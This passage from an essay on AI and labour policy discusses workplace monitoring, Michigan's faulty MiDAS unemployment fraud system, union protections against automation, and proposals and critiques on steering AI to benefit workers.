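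Employers are much further ahead with tools of their own. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe a large call-centre contractor in Colombia that used cameras in employees' homes to record when they stopped typing, ate at their desks or looked at a phone. The employer usually owns the software that can measure what agents contribute, and can just as easily use it to monitor them.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

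Automation has already gone badly wrong for unemployed people. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to search for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers'. MiDAS used fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI. If an employer reported $3,900 in wages for a 13-week quarter, the system could spread the sum evenly and count it as $300 a week. Someone who had earned it all in the first six weeks, lost the job and then truthfully claimed benefits would appear to have lied.

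The system sent the suspect a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked after their benefits ended. If they didn't answer in time, it treated them as guilty. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds to collect.

The state later reviewed the decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The error rate remained high even with staff involved, perhaps because an official who sees "fraud" on the screen tends to look for confirmation. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

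The case is relevant to Anthropic's framework, which recommends modern benefit systems that process claims faster and match records in real time to catch fraud. Better software could avoid Michigan's arithmetic error, but the worst damage came from the rules around the software, which let the agency punish people before hearing their side. A state that used AI to approve claims quickly, and left every accusation of fraud to a person who had spoken to the claimant, would get most of the speed with much less of the danger.

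### Does consulting workers change anything?

The clearest evidence comes from contracts. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood screenwriters won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI writing tools. Casino and hotel workers in Las Vegas negotiated severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. Denise would have received $22,000 on those terms, or about 27 weeks of her old pay. The clause also makes automation slightly more expensive, so it may affect whether employers automate as well as what happens to workers afterwards.

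These cases show that workers can change the terms on which employers introduce AI, at least where they have a strong union and the power to strike. They don't show that consultation alone would have the same effect. In OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance firms in seven countries, workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. But employers who consult their staff probably treat them better in other ways too. No study appears to have assigned consultation at random, although a company introducing AI at 40 sites could easily consult workers first at 20 of them, chosen at random.

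EPI (2026), a think tank close to the unions, argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position, because employers' power is what makes technology threatening. On this view, a right to be consulted does little for workers who can't refuse what their employer proposes.

### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think the market produces too little AI that makes workers' expertise more valuable, and propose nine ways for government to encourage it.

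| Direction | What government would do |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use its spending in both sectors to favour AI that supports staff |
| Government expertise | Create a federal AI unit to advise other agencies |
| Research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can make good decisions together |
| Contests | Offer prizes for the best tools instead of buying to a fixed specification |
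| Tax | Tax hiring and training no more heavily than equipment and software |
| Competition policy | Examine mergers more strictly, so that start-ups need not build for dominant firms |
| Worker voice | Create formal channels for workers' input, and limit untested or intrusive AI |
| Ownership of expertise | Protect people whose work trains a model |
| Licensing | Let people with better tools take on tasks now reserved for others |

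The tax proposal addresses cases in which a firm automates only because labour is taxed more than software. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $45,000 a year before tax and software that does the same work costs $47,000. If tax adds $8,000 for the handler and $1,000 for the software, the insurer pays $53,000 for the handler or $48,000 for the software, so it automates even though the software uses more resources. If the taxes were equal, it would keep the handler.

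Licensing matters most for expertise-levelling. Anthropic wants states to shorten the path into licensed jobs without changing what licence-holders may do, which would help Denise become a practical nurse sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues go further and also want to let nurses with good AI tools do some of what only doctors may do now, though they expect the professions to resist.

The protection for expertise would apply to people like Denise, whose recorded calls may have trained the system that replaced her. One agent's calls would be hard to price among those of thousands, so a union could probably get more by negotiating a single payment for everyone.

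Most of these measures are aimed at people who have jobs. The think tank Equitable Growth addresses those who have already lost one in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), arguing that uncertainty about the speed and scale of AI's effects is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can help workers now. That uncertainty does favour policies such as wage insurance, which costs little if few people lose their jobs, over a large training system, which would waste money in any scenario if it were built for the wrong occupations.

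### Can governments steer technology?

AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that nobody in Washington can know enough to steer AI in workers' favour. It notes that bank tellers survived the cash machine because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them, and that GPS helped create ride-hailing and delivery apps. Officials trying to protect map-readers would have missed both. It finds no clear market failure to correct, and would limit government to training, competition and the safety net. Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* is friendlier to intervention but reaches a similar conclusion, and favours giving workers more power and redistributing the gains. Gans, whose critique AEI summarises, wants technology to make incomes more equal but also doubts that anyone can say which AI is "pro-worker".

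This is a strong objection to officials choosing designs. The teller example is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of US tellers has fallen steeply since around 2010 as customers moved to their phones. But it still supports the point about prediction, since few economists would have forecast both the survival of teller jobs and their later decline.

AEI's objection is weaker against the rest of the list. Governments already influence technology through what they tax and buy, and public insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health care. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. The law is good evidence that government can get an industry to adopt a technology quickly, but weaker evidence that it can pick one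 staff will welcome, since many doctors blame these records for hours of extra typing. Unequal taxes on people and software are also the kind of distortion that AEI asks to see, and correcting them requires no forecast.

Acemoglu (2026) repeated the case for redirecting AI in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, published in July after these criticisms had appeared. The two sides are closer on practical measures than their language suggests, since both want more competition and better training. They disagree mainly about whether to compensate people after the effects appear or try to change the effects beforehand. Denise has already lost her job, so only compensation and help with the next job can still make a difference to her. Redirecting AI could help the people still answering calls at other insurers.
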